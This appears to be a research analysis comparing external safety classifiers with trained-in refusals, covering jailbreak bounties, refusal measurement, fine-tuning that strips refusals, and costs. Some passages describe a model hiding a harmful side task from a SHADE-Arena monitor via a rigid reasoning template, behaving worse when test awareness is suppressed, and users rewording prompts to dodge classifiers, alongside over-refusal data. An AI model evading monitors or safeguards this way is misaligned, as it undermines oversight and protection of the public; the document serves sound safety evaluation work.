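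The new system card adds a warning about the quality of the helpful-only version. Red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 made overoptimistic plans, presented guesses as figures and rarely came up with new ideas. Anthropic says other versions had these faults too, but that they may have been more pronounced in the helpful-only version it used, and that it is working on the problem.

This makes one of the September results hard to interpret. Biology experts who had tested both generations rated Mythos 5.1 as no better than Mythos 5, and sometimes worse. The new model may have been no more useful for this work, or training away the refusals may have damaged it more than it damaged Mythos 5. Underestimating the model's abilities would matter because the company uses these tests to help decide how much protection a model needs.

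The name Mythos 5.1 is also used for two versions of the model. In the system card's tests, it means the model with no safeguards, but vetted customers receive a version whose safeguards are relaxed, not entirely removed. A customer who tries to reproduce a result may therefore be using a more restricted system than Anthropic's testers did.

### Problems that remain after the refusals are gone

A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. In one CB-1 transcript, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5 identified the format as a biosecurity evaluation and gave this as part of its reason for helping. Anthropic researchers studied this in the bare Mythos 5 by suppressing activation directions that seemed to represent awareness of being tested. In 200 scenarios, suppressing one of three such directions made the model mention testing less often and behave worse, including cooperating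 more with misuse. Some arbitrary directions suppressed as a control had comparable effects on bad behaviour, so the evidence that test awareness was the cause is weak. Help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons stayed rare throughout.

Testers may also fail to draw out an ability that the model is willing to use. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. Mythos 5 never refused when it could reason in writing first, but it almost always mentioned the side task in reasoning that the monitor could read, so it almost never succeeded. An automated search then found a prompt that had the model reason in a rigid template with no room for the side task, and the model's success rate rose to 9.2%. Without that search, testers could have mistaken the effect of a poor prompt for a lack of ability, even though there were no refusals to remove.

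Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty about its helpful-only variants, without training new models, by running each variant on the RNA and virus-shell tests that the final model completes without refusing. Removing refusals should have almost no effect on those tests, so any consistent difference from the final model's scores would come from the variant's different training. If a variant scored lower, testing it on known weapons would probably also understate the final model's knowledge of them.

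## What can outside researchers observe under each approach?

A developer's own testers can switch the classifiers off, train a helpful-only variant and look up a classifier's scores. Researchers outside the company can observe different things depending on their access. With a chat account, they see answers and notices. With the API, the interface that lets other programs send requests to a model, they also get a structured record of each response. A few vetted partners and evaluators can use a model with some of its safeguards lifted. Some developers also publish their models' weights, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run.

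| Access | When a classifier fires | When the model itself refuses | Can the researcher read activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | A notice, and an answer from another model | Ordinary text | No |
| API | A refusal code, usually with a policy area | Ordinary text | No |
| Privileged access | Rarely or never happens | Ordinary text, unless the developer supplies a version without refusal training | Only if the developer agrees |
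| Downloaded weights | The host's classifiers are absent | Text, plus the probability of every possible next word | Yes |

The first two rows describe Anthropic's products, and most outsiders have only that kind of access. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic never released Mythos 5 to the public, so independent evaluators couldn't test it directly. They had to study the model through Fable 5, with the classifiers on.

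### What the API reveals

When a classifier stops an API request to Fable 5, the researcher's program receives a normal response with the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five policy areas that can accompany this stop reason: cyber harm, biological harm, frontier model development, extraction of the model's reasoning, and general harms. Some refusals come with no policy area. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, refusals the model writes itself arrive as ordinary text. An outsider can therefore often tell which component refused, at least when the developer reports refusals this openly.

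Anthropic's documentation isn't entirely consistent about how refusals are labeled. The *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* states that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both carry the refusal code, and that the policy area shows which classifier fired. If so, a refusal with no policy area could be either kind. The documented record also contains no score or threshold, so a researcher can't tell whether a harmless prompt barely exceeded the classifier's threshold.

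By default, the API blocks a flagged request. A researcher can ask it to hand flagged requests to another model instead, and the response then names the model that answered. But after one handoff, the API can send later turns of the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. Those turns carry no handoff marker because no classifier flagged them, so a researcher who counts only markers will attribute them to the wrong model.

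A classifier can also fire halfway through an answer. If the API is streaming the text as the model writes it, the second model continues from what the first wrote, so the answer comes from two models. Without streaming, the API discards the partial answer and the second model starts again. The same prompt can therefore produce different kinds of data depending on the streaming setting, which most researchers would choose for convenience.

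*Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) evaluation software, warns that a refusal scored as zero is indistinguishable from a genuine failure at the task. The software can stop with an error when a model refuses, and it logs which model produced each answer. The guide also says that the API doesn't reveal which policy area caused a fallback, but this may have changed, since Anthropic's current documentation shows the area in the handoff marker.

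Evaluators of Fable 5 had to choose between a "pure" score, which tries to exclude the fallback model's influence, and a "practical" score, which includes refusals and fallbacks. Artificial Analysis (2026) included fallback answers in its scores and recorded fallbacks in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, although Anthropic had put the rate at under 5% of sessions in ordinary use.

It is hard to work back from a blended score to the main model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests coding work at the command line, Anthropic reported 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of its attempts falling back to Opus 4.8 partway through. If the flagged attempts had been typical, we would expect about

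0.791 × 88.0% + 0.209 × 82.7% = 86.9%.

The 2.6-point gap could be due to chance, to the classifiers flagging harder tasks, or to Opus 4.8 doing badly when it took over another model's work. An outsider who knew only the fallback rate and the scores for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 would have estimated Mythos 5's score at 84.7%, more than three points too low.

Results can also go out of date quickly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade one day and got a normal answer soon afterwards. After Anthropic later re-released Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity classifier, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reported that the model scored 54.8% on a software engineering test, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor attributed the drop to the classifier. The example responses in Anthropic's documentation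 name the model but not the classifier version, so researchers have to record the date instead, which may not be enough to identify the version they tested.

Outsiders can also lose all access to a model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all customers on June 12, three days after the launch, to comply with a US export control order.

### The safeguard that users could not see

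Blocks and fallbacks leave a record that a careful researcher can use. When Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, one safeguard, described earlier, silently weakened its help with frontier AI development and left no such record.

Anthropic disclosed this, but not prominently. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that the launch post named only the three kinds of safeguard that users could see. The fourth appeared in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers began objecting within hours. By June 10 Anthropic had apologised and told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible.

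The primary record of the change is the card's changelog, where Anthropic states in the June 11 entry that it has updated the safeguard's behaviour and that the card now describes a fallback to an Opus model. Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment properties of models with the earlier safeguard. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the deleted description in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, along with a message to developers promising visible fallbacks "starting this week" and refusal reasons for API users, with support for automatic fallback a few days later. So Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days, but a researcher with data from that week can't be sure when the altered answers stopped.

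Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. Mowshowitz agrees that a visible downgrade lets an attacker learn which prompts trip the classifier, so the developer has to widen the classifier to compensate. He still thinks the silent version was unacceptable, because people would start to suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd. Scientists also need the notice, because they can exclude an altered answer only if they know it was altered.

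Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Researchers surveying the model's general behaviour would hardly notice such a small effect. But within those organisations, the safeguard would have affected around 30% of requests if they sent an average amount of traffic, or about 3% if they sent ten times the average. Researchers testing whether Fable 5 could speed up AI development, a standard safety question, would have been asking for the kind of help that the safeguard weakened. The model's scores would have been too low, and the researchers could not have learned why from their data.

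An outsider also could not check whether the intervention did only what Anthropic intended. Anthropic expected little effect on the model beyond limiting its help with frontier development. In the card's surviving discussion of the first version, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning and apparent distress in the model. It found no increase in apparent distress from the version it launched, but this does not show that the model otherwise reasoned normally.

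Training can also hide things. Mowshowitz points out that every AI company inhibits some outputs in ways users can't see, and that the companies often don't know everything their training has inhibited. But training affects everyone who uses the same weights, so researchers can at least reproduce the result, while a runtime intervention can be switched on or off between two requests.

### What missing answers do to a measurement

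Suppose a researcher sends a model 1,000 prompts, 200 of them on sensitive topics, to measure how often it volunteers details the user didn't ask for. Suppose also that it does so on 10% of the ordinary prompts and 40% of the sensitive ones. That is 80 ordinary prompts and 80 sensitive ones, so the true rate is 160 out of 1,000, or 16%.

Suppose a classifier blocks 160 of the 200 sensitive prompts, whether or not the model would have shown the behaviour. All 800 ordinary prompts get through and produce 80 cases. The remaining 40 sensitive prompts produce 16, so the researcher can observe 96 cases in 840 answers.

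| How she treats the 160 stopped prompts | Calculation | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 96 / 840 | 11.4% |
| Doesn't notice that another model, with a rate of 5%, answered them | (96 + 8) / 1,000 | 10.4% |
| Counts them as missing | 96 / 1,000 to 256 / 1,000 | 9.6% to 25.6% |

Dropping the blocked prompts seems like the cautious choice, but it leaves a sample with too few sensitive prompts in it. Only the last method gives an answer that must include the truth. If k of N prompts visibly show the behaviour and the classifier stops m of them, the true rate p satisfies

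k/N ≤ p ≤ (k + m)/N.

The width of that range is the share of prompts the classifier stopped. When the classifier stops 160 of 1,000 prompts, the range is 16 percentage points, too wide to be very useful.

She can get a better estimate if she labelled the prompts by topic beforehand. The model shows the behaviour on 40% of the 40 sensitive prompts that got through. Restoring sensitive prompts to their original 20% share gives an estimate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points because 40 prompts is a small sample.

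This correction works only because the classifier blocked answers regardless of whether they showed the behaviour. An exchange classifier also reads the answer, and it may well block more of the answers that volunteer dangerous details. In the worst case, it blocks all 80 sensitive answers that show the behaviour and 80 of the 120 that don't. The remaining 40 then show no cases, and the same correction gives 8%, half the true rate. An outside researcher can't tell from the remaining answers whether the blocking depended on the behaviour. The developer may be able to tell, if the model wrote the blocked answers and the company kept them.

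If the model itself had refused those 160 prompts, no data about its behaviour would be missing, and the rate at which it gives details would be 9.6%. Data would be missing only if the researcher wanted to know what the model would have done without trained-in refusals. She would then have the same range of 9.6% to 25.6%, and switching off a classifier wouldn't narrow it.

### Reading refusals from text

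A trained-in refusal comes without a code to identify it, so researchers have to recognise it from the text. When there are thousands of answers, they usually use another language model as the judge. Al Hasan and Biswas tested how reliable such judges are in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (May 2026). They ran 21 open-weight assistant models on four sets of prompts and collected over 7.1 million answers. Two judge models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, labelled each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

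The judges agreed closely about over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts. The correlation between their measured rates was 0.990. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.847. On one benchmark, they measured over-refusal rates of 8.61% and 8.71% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The two judges agreed much less about how often a model gave a harmful answer to a harmful prompt, with a correlation of 0.356. For the same Llama model, the rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. Most disagreements concerned answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning at the start. Many of the models had rates close to zero, where a few borderline answers can change the comparison a lot, so the low correlation may make the judges seem less reliable than they are.

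One of the researchers checked 50 cases by hand to see which judge was better. The paper describes all 50 as disagreements between the two judges, but it reports that the researcher agreed with the Llama judge in 47 cases and the Qwen judge in 41. Those counts add up to 88, and they could not total more than 50 if the judges had given different labels each time.

Outsiders can therefore count plain refusals fairly well without the developer's help. This may become harder as developers move towards safe completions, which resemble the answers the judges disagreed on. The measured refusal rate also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. The model Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless prompts on one benchmark and 1.56% on another.

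A classifier's decision, by contrast, is exact. If the developer reports it, as Anthropic does through its API, outside researchers can identify blocks without a judge. They still need one to decide whether a block was a mistake, and a wrongly blocked prompt can be as ambiguous as a borderline answer.

### Do classifiers block legitimate safety research?

There is some evidence that external classifiers affect harmless research, but most of it is anecdotal. In the revised system card, Anthropic describes its frontier development classifiers as narrow, aimed at work such as pretraining pipelines and accelerator design, and expects them not to affect the vast majority of AI research. Anthropic acknowledges in its API documentation that harmless machine learning work can trigger them.

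Mowshowitz quotes one user who said that Fable 5 helped with interpretability research as long as he kept mentioning safety and never used the word "improve". Another claimed to have removed every mention of red-teaming and adversaries from a project. Mowshowitz presumes that these people were mostly joking or guessing. He couldn't ask Fable 5 about its own system card, a safety document that also discusses biology and hacking at length, but he hadn't otherwise triggered the classifiers.

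Nathan Lambert argued in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that academics and nonprofit researchers should have access without the safeguards. He works on open models, and his complaint covers access to AI research tools in general as well as safety work.

The classifier for reasoning extraction is the most concrete obstacle. It can block a prompt that asks the model to write out its reasoning in the answer, for example in a scratchpad before the final response. Researchers often use scratchpads to study how a model reaches a decision. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and instead offers a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's own testers got Mythos 5 to succeed more often on SHADE-Arena by making it reason in a rigid template. An outsider who tried a similar prompt on Fable 5 might get a refusal.

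Anthropic reported in September 2026 low volumes of false positives for biology, frontier development and reasoning extraction, categories in which it charges for refusals even when the model has produced no output. But a low volume across all customers could still be a high rate among the few who do safety research. Nobody appears to have published that rate, although a researcher could estimate it by sending the API a fixed set of ordinary safety-research requests every month.

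Refusals can hinder safety research even when no dedicated classifier targets it. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, a small 2025 test, ran the same 100 items three times on four models. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave degraded or partial answers. The test used hosted models, so an outsider can't be sure the refusals came from the weights, and all four models are now old.

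### What downloaded weights add

Even the most detailed API record doesn't let researchers read or change a model's activations, which is why almost all the interpretability results on refusal described earlier come from open models.

When a researcher runs a model's weights herself, they don't change between experiments, and no host can withdraw them or send a prompt to another model. Al Hasan and Biswas ran their models on their own hardware and always took the most probable next token, so that others could reproduce the answers. A researcher with the weights can also see how much probability the model gave to refusing, even when it complied, which is a finer measure of refusal than the text alone.

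Researchers who download a model get the effects of its refusal training but not the host's external classifiers. Every model in Al Hasan and Biswas's results refused at least some harmless prompts on the OR-Bench benchmark, from 0.04% for Mistral-7B to 40.70% for Airavata. The researchers describe no separate classifier, so these refusals came from the models themselves. A researcher who wants a model without these refusals has to suppress the refusal direction, retrain the model, or start from the base model if the developer has published it, though base models sometimes refuse too.

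Outsiders can study the internals of an unmodified model only if the developer releases its weights, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifier. A developer who wants a downloadable model to decline dangerous requests therefore has to train the refusals in or keep the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. So the models that outsiders can examine most closely are the ones whose developers have the strongest reason to build safety into the weights. A closed model behind good classifiers might have less refusal training, but only the developer and the people it chooses could examine its internals, which is a problem for the argument that classifiers make models easier to study.

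## Which approach resists misuse better?

Under the argument for classifiers, developers should rely on them only as far as security allows. So it matters how often attacks get past each safeguard, and what protection is left when one is missing.

### What classifiers added to refusals in 2025

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues published an early large test of prototype classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a single attack that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, and none got all ten answers with even half the detail that a helpful-only model gives.

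The guarded model had also been trained to refuse, so the bounty results alone don't show which safeguard was responsible. To find out, the researchers took a random tenth of the participants' prompts and measured how often those prompts succeeded against four configurations.

| Model | Classifiers | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | None | about 16% |
| Refusal-trained | None | about 14% |
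| Refusal-trained | Input | 2% |
| Refusal-trained | Input and output | 0.5% |

Even the helpful-only model gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time, probably because participants had altered the questions so much to get past the safeguards that the answers no longer contained what graders were looking for. A second test, on chemical weapons, avoided this problem by using only prompts that had worked on a helpful-only model. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the refusal-trained model alone and less than 5% of the time against the same model with improved classifiers.

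The two tests gave fairly similar results. Refusals stopped about one in eight otherwise successful attacks in the first test and one in seven in the second. Classifiers then stopped more than nine in ten of the rest.

This measures what classifiers add to refusals. It doesn't compare classifiers with refusals, because the classifiers always had a refusal-trained model behind them. For a direct comparison, the table would need a row for a helpful-only model with both classifiers. The existing rows do limit what that row could contain. With both safeguards in place, 0.5% of the prompts succeeded. Removing the refusals could let through only those prompts that refusals had been stopping, which were about 2% of the total. So the success rate p against classifiers alone should satisfy

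0.5% ≤ p ≤ 0.5% + (16% − 14%) = 2.5%.

The upper limit applies if the classifiers would have missed every prompt that the refusals stopped. The calculation also assumes that refusal training never makes an attack more likely to succeed, and it uses rounded figures. Still, 2.5% is far below the 14% that got past refusals alone, so classifiers alone would very probably have done better on these prompts. But removing the refusals could have allowed up to five times as many successful attacks.

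These prompts came from people who were attacking both safeguards at once. They presumably dropped wording that the model plainly refused, which would make refusals look weaker than they are against ordinary malicious requests. When Anthropic sent Mythos 5 simple harmful requests with the classifiers off, the model avoided helping in 97% of cases.

An attacker who faced only classifiers would also write different prompts, and might need less disguise without refusals to get around. Disguising a request tends to make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. With less disguise, the attacker might get better answers, though nobody seems to have measured this.

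### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported red-teaming results for four classifier systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Guarded model | Queries | Vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
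|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals in the last column treat discoveries as a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate. Attackers found one vulnerability in the production system. The chance of finding one or none would have been only 2.5% if the expected number had been 5.57, and the chance of finding at least one would have been only 2.5% if it had been 0.025. Dividing these two expected numbers by 198 gives the interval per thousand queries.

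The production system's rate is about a quarter of the oldest system's, but their intervals mostly overlap. The difference could still be real, so it helps to test it directly. The production system received 22% of the two systems' combined queries. If both were equally robust, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the production system, and the chance of at most one turning up there would have been about 15%, so the lower rate is weak evidence of an improvement.

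The three newer systems all use exchange classifiers, which read the prompt and answer together. Combined, they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no more robust than the oldest system, a result at least this favourable would occur about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that exchange classifiers helped, but there is hardly any evidence that the production system is more robust than the cascade.

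These numbers understate the uncertainty, because one skilled person can find several vulnerabilities, and those discoveries are not independent. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants sample questions with grading rubrics, and raising the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes should have made finding vulnerabilities easier or more worthwhile. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them.

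A bounty also tests a system only against the people who enter. In the cascade's bounty, nobody found an attack that made the system answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Participants in the production system's bounty found no universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether those experts would have found one.

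### Results for newer models

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic reported that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic expects that it cannot completely rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. In a separate statement about access to Fable 5, the company said that red-teaming had totalled thousands of hours and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks.

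Amazon researchers soon found one of these narrower bypasses, and their report led to the export control order that took Fable 5 offline. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because its tests showed that weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. As of June 30, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

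Anthropic made this repair within about three weeks of the launch by training a classifier, and the post mentions no change to the guarded model. To fix the same problem through trained-in refusals, Anthropic would have had to retrain the model and check that nothing else had changed.

In July, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) followed with an independent comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard*. They tested four companies' flagship models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that experts had put together. They called an attack universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

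| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

If 3 in every 1,000 random attacks succeed against a model, a test of 1,000 attacks would still find no failures about 5% of the time. The researchers' techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so many combinations could work even at a much lower success rate. The researchers also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) included an iterative campaign, and concludes that sustained automated attacks can still reliably break even the best-tested frontier models.

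The leaderboard compares whole products, so it doesn't cleanly separate models with classifiers from models without them. Companies differ in how they train refusals as well as in what they put around their models. Gemini 3.1 Pro may well have detectors of its own, since researchers at Google DeepMind have described building production-ready probes for Gemini.

Claude Opus 4.6 is closer to a recent frontier model without classifiers, at least for hacking, because it has no cyber safeguards that block requests. Anthropic included it in an internal test that gave an automated attacker 400 turns to complete a short offensive cyber task. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. This fits the 2025 results, but Fable 5 is a newer model with different training, so the classifiers may not account for the whole difference. The tasks were also mostly simple.

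### How later fine-tuning erodes refusals

Trained-in refusals are stored in a model's weights, so any later training can weaken them. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned five open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on only ten harmful examples. The models then gave harmful answers to between 68% and 79% of harmful prompts in three standard test sets.

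Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on maths problems, medical questions and general instructions, and a small Gemma model on maths alone. Attacks on the fine-tuned models succeeded 33% to 46% of the time, compared with about 7% for the Llama model at the start of one training run. A company that adapts a model to answer medical questions could therefore unintentionally remove much of the model's refusal behaviour.

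Asif and Amiri explain this with the cone of refusal directions described earlier. During ordinary fine-tuning, harmful prompts produced less and less activity along those directions, and the directions themselves moved. The proposed remedy leaves the original weights frozen and trains small edits to the activations, with a penalty on any edit that disturbs refusal. If h is an activation before the edit and h̃ the same activation after it, training minimises

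L = L_task + λ · average of ‖P(h̃ − h)‖².

Here P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An edit at right angles to those directions adds no penalty, so the model can still learn its new task. In one set of runs on Llama, attacks succeeded 41% of the time with λ = 0, 12% with λ = 0.1 and 7% with λ = 0.5. The model's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.781 to 0.772 and 0.749 as λ rose. In the main comparisons on the three standard test sets, attacks on models trained with this method succeeded at most 7% of the time.

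This would protect a company from damaging its model by accident. It can't stop an attacker who has the weights, because the attacker chooses the training method and can leave the penalty out. The experiments covered only fairly small open models, so the percentages may not carry over to frontier models.

An external text classifier doesn't have this weakness when fine-tuning happens on the developer's servers, since the customer's training doesn't change it. A probe is less safe. In Duan's tests, fine-tuning the guarded model noticeably damaged probes in about half of cases.

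### When each safeguard fails

If someone steals a model's weights, or the developer publishes them, external classifiers no longer protect the model. Trained-in refusals remain in the weights, but training on ten examples may be enough to remove most of them, and Arditi and colleagues could suppress refusal without any training. Anyone able to steal a frontier model could probably do the same. Refusals help more when the weights are public, because many people will run the model unmodified, although one person can still remove the refusals and share the modified version.

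Classifiers also offer no protection on subjects they don't cover. In its July account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists fraud and scams without a hacking element, general financial crime and theft from cryptocurrency wallets as outside the scope of its cyber classifiers. Anthropic covers some of the excluded activities with other classifiers, and doesn't consider every excluded activity harmful. For requests involving the rest, the main safeguard is the model's own judgement. A helpful-only model behind the same classifiers would presumably help with many of them.

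A company can also protect one subject well and neglect another. In expert attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. Refusals have gaps too. Aziz and colleagues found that models refused fewer than half of harmful prompts in some rare languages.

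Neither safeguard deals well with misuse spread over many requests. A classifier scores one exchange at a time, and the model has access only to the current conversation, so both can miss a plan whose separate steps look harmless. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to look for such attacks. This monitoring is separate from both safeguards and would work the same way with either.

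Blocking some of the steps can still help. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model of a project in which every step has to succeed. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting all ten is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

In this model, the steps are independent and equally hard, and the attacker cannot get help elsewhere. The last assumption is doubtful. Timm and colleagues warn that people blocked by one company's safeguards can look for another model that will help them. Someone who needs only four missing answers may find them elsewhere, and the first company won't see that in its logs.

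Classifiers can also fail because of the software around them, as the programming error in the first bug bounty showed. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that infrastructure bugs can be effective jailbreaks. A trained-in refusal doesn't depend on that software, so it still works when the connection between the model and its classifier breaks.

### What could a developer leave out of training?

The evidence favours classifiers by a wide margin for a hosted model, on the subjects its classifiers cover. Sharma and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison, but their four configurations don't include classifiers on a helpful-only model. Anthropic could make that comparison by putting identical classifiers around a helpful-only variant and the final model, then paying separate groups to attack each system, since the prompts that work best against one may not work best against the other.

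Until someone runs that test, a developer could reasonably consider leaving out refusal training only in subjects that a strong classifier covers, such as biological weapons. The estimate above suggests that this would multiply successful attacks by between one and five. Even a fivefold increase might be tolerable if the developer can catch repeat attackers early. But it would be serious in subjects where the model's worst answers could help someone cause mass casualties, and companies build their best classifiers for those subjects.

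The developer would also have to be confident that nobody will steal the weights. A thief could immediately use a model that never learned to refuse biology questions. If the model had been trained to refuse, the thief would first have to get past the refusals, though that would probably be easy.

Developers still need refusal training for subjects without a classifier, and that training may also make the model refuse some biology questions. If so, dropping the biology examples would remove some protection without eliminating biology refusals.

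## What does each approach cost?

Every safeguard has drawbacks besides the attacks it misses. It can add computation to each request, turn away harmless users, make the model worse at ordinary work, and give researchers more versions to build and test. The overhead of running classifiers is well documented. Trained-in refusals require resources mostly before release, and these are harder to measure.

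### Computation per request

The 2025 classifiers were expensive to run. Sharma and colleagues guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimated from a sample of real traffic that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, setting the overhead of the oldest design at 100.

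| System | Relative overhead | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first row is a different implementation of the 2025 system's design, with a smaller internal model as its output classifier and Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the model it protects. So the 100 in that row isn't equivalent to the 23.7% extra computation reported for the 2025 system, and the 0.073% doesn't supersede the refusal figure that Sharma and colleagues reported. Anthropic reports that the newest system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The percentage would presumably be higher for a model that needs less computation, because the second-stage classifier uses the same amount whichever model it protects.

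Most of the saving comes from running the expensive classifier less often. In the 2025 re-use study, Cunningham and colleagues write the cost of a two-stage system as

C = c₁ + f · c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage on one exchange and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second. In the cascade, the first stage costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit,

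C = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of those 0.43 units, or 77%. Running the second stage on everything would take 1 unit, so the cascade should reduce the total by a factor of 2.3. The table shows a larger drop, from 150 to 27.8, a factor of 5.4. Newer models and a more efficient pipeline explain a factor of about 3, leaving about 1.8 for the cascade itself. This is somewhat less than 2.3, possibly because the published inputs are approximate.

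With 77% of the cost in the first stage, the obvious next step was to find a cheaper first stage. A linear probe needs only two operations per activation, a multiplication and an addition. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, which they describe as having 46 layers and a width of 4,096:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B has about 4 billion parameters and needs about two operations for each, or 8 billion. That is about 21,000 times as many as the probe needs.

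The dimensions in this example are wrong. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) supports the figure of 4 billion parameters for the small model but doesn't list layers or widths. Ji's *Gemma explained* (2025), a guide on Google's developer blog, lists 62 layers and a width of 5,376 for the 27B model. The figure of 46 layers is for Gemma 2 27B, from the previous generation, according to the model list in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025). With the correct dimensions, the probe has 333,312 weights instead of 188,416 and needs about 667,000 operations per token. That is still about 12,000 times less computation than the small classifier needs, so the mistake doesn't affect the argument.

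If the probe takes almost no compute, the formula reduces to f · c₂. In the production system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the total is 0.055 units. That is 7.9 times less than the cascade's 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the reduction comes from removing the first stage's compute, which lowers the total from 0.43 units to 0.10, and the rest comes from escalating fewer exchanges.

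Classifiers can also add delay. According to the re-use study, a small prompt classifier can run alongside the main model without delaying the first word, and a second stage delays only the exchanges that reach it. When the system checks answers, a separate classifier lags at least one step behind the model, but a probe can score each token as the model produces it.

Trained-in refusals need no second program. They add almost no computation unless the developer trains the model to reason in writing about safety before it answers, as in one of the methods Nguyen and colleagues compared.

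### False refusals and the breadth of a classifier

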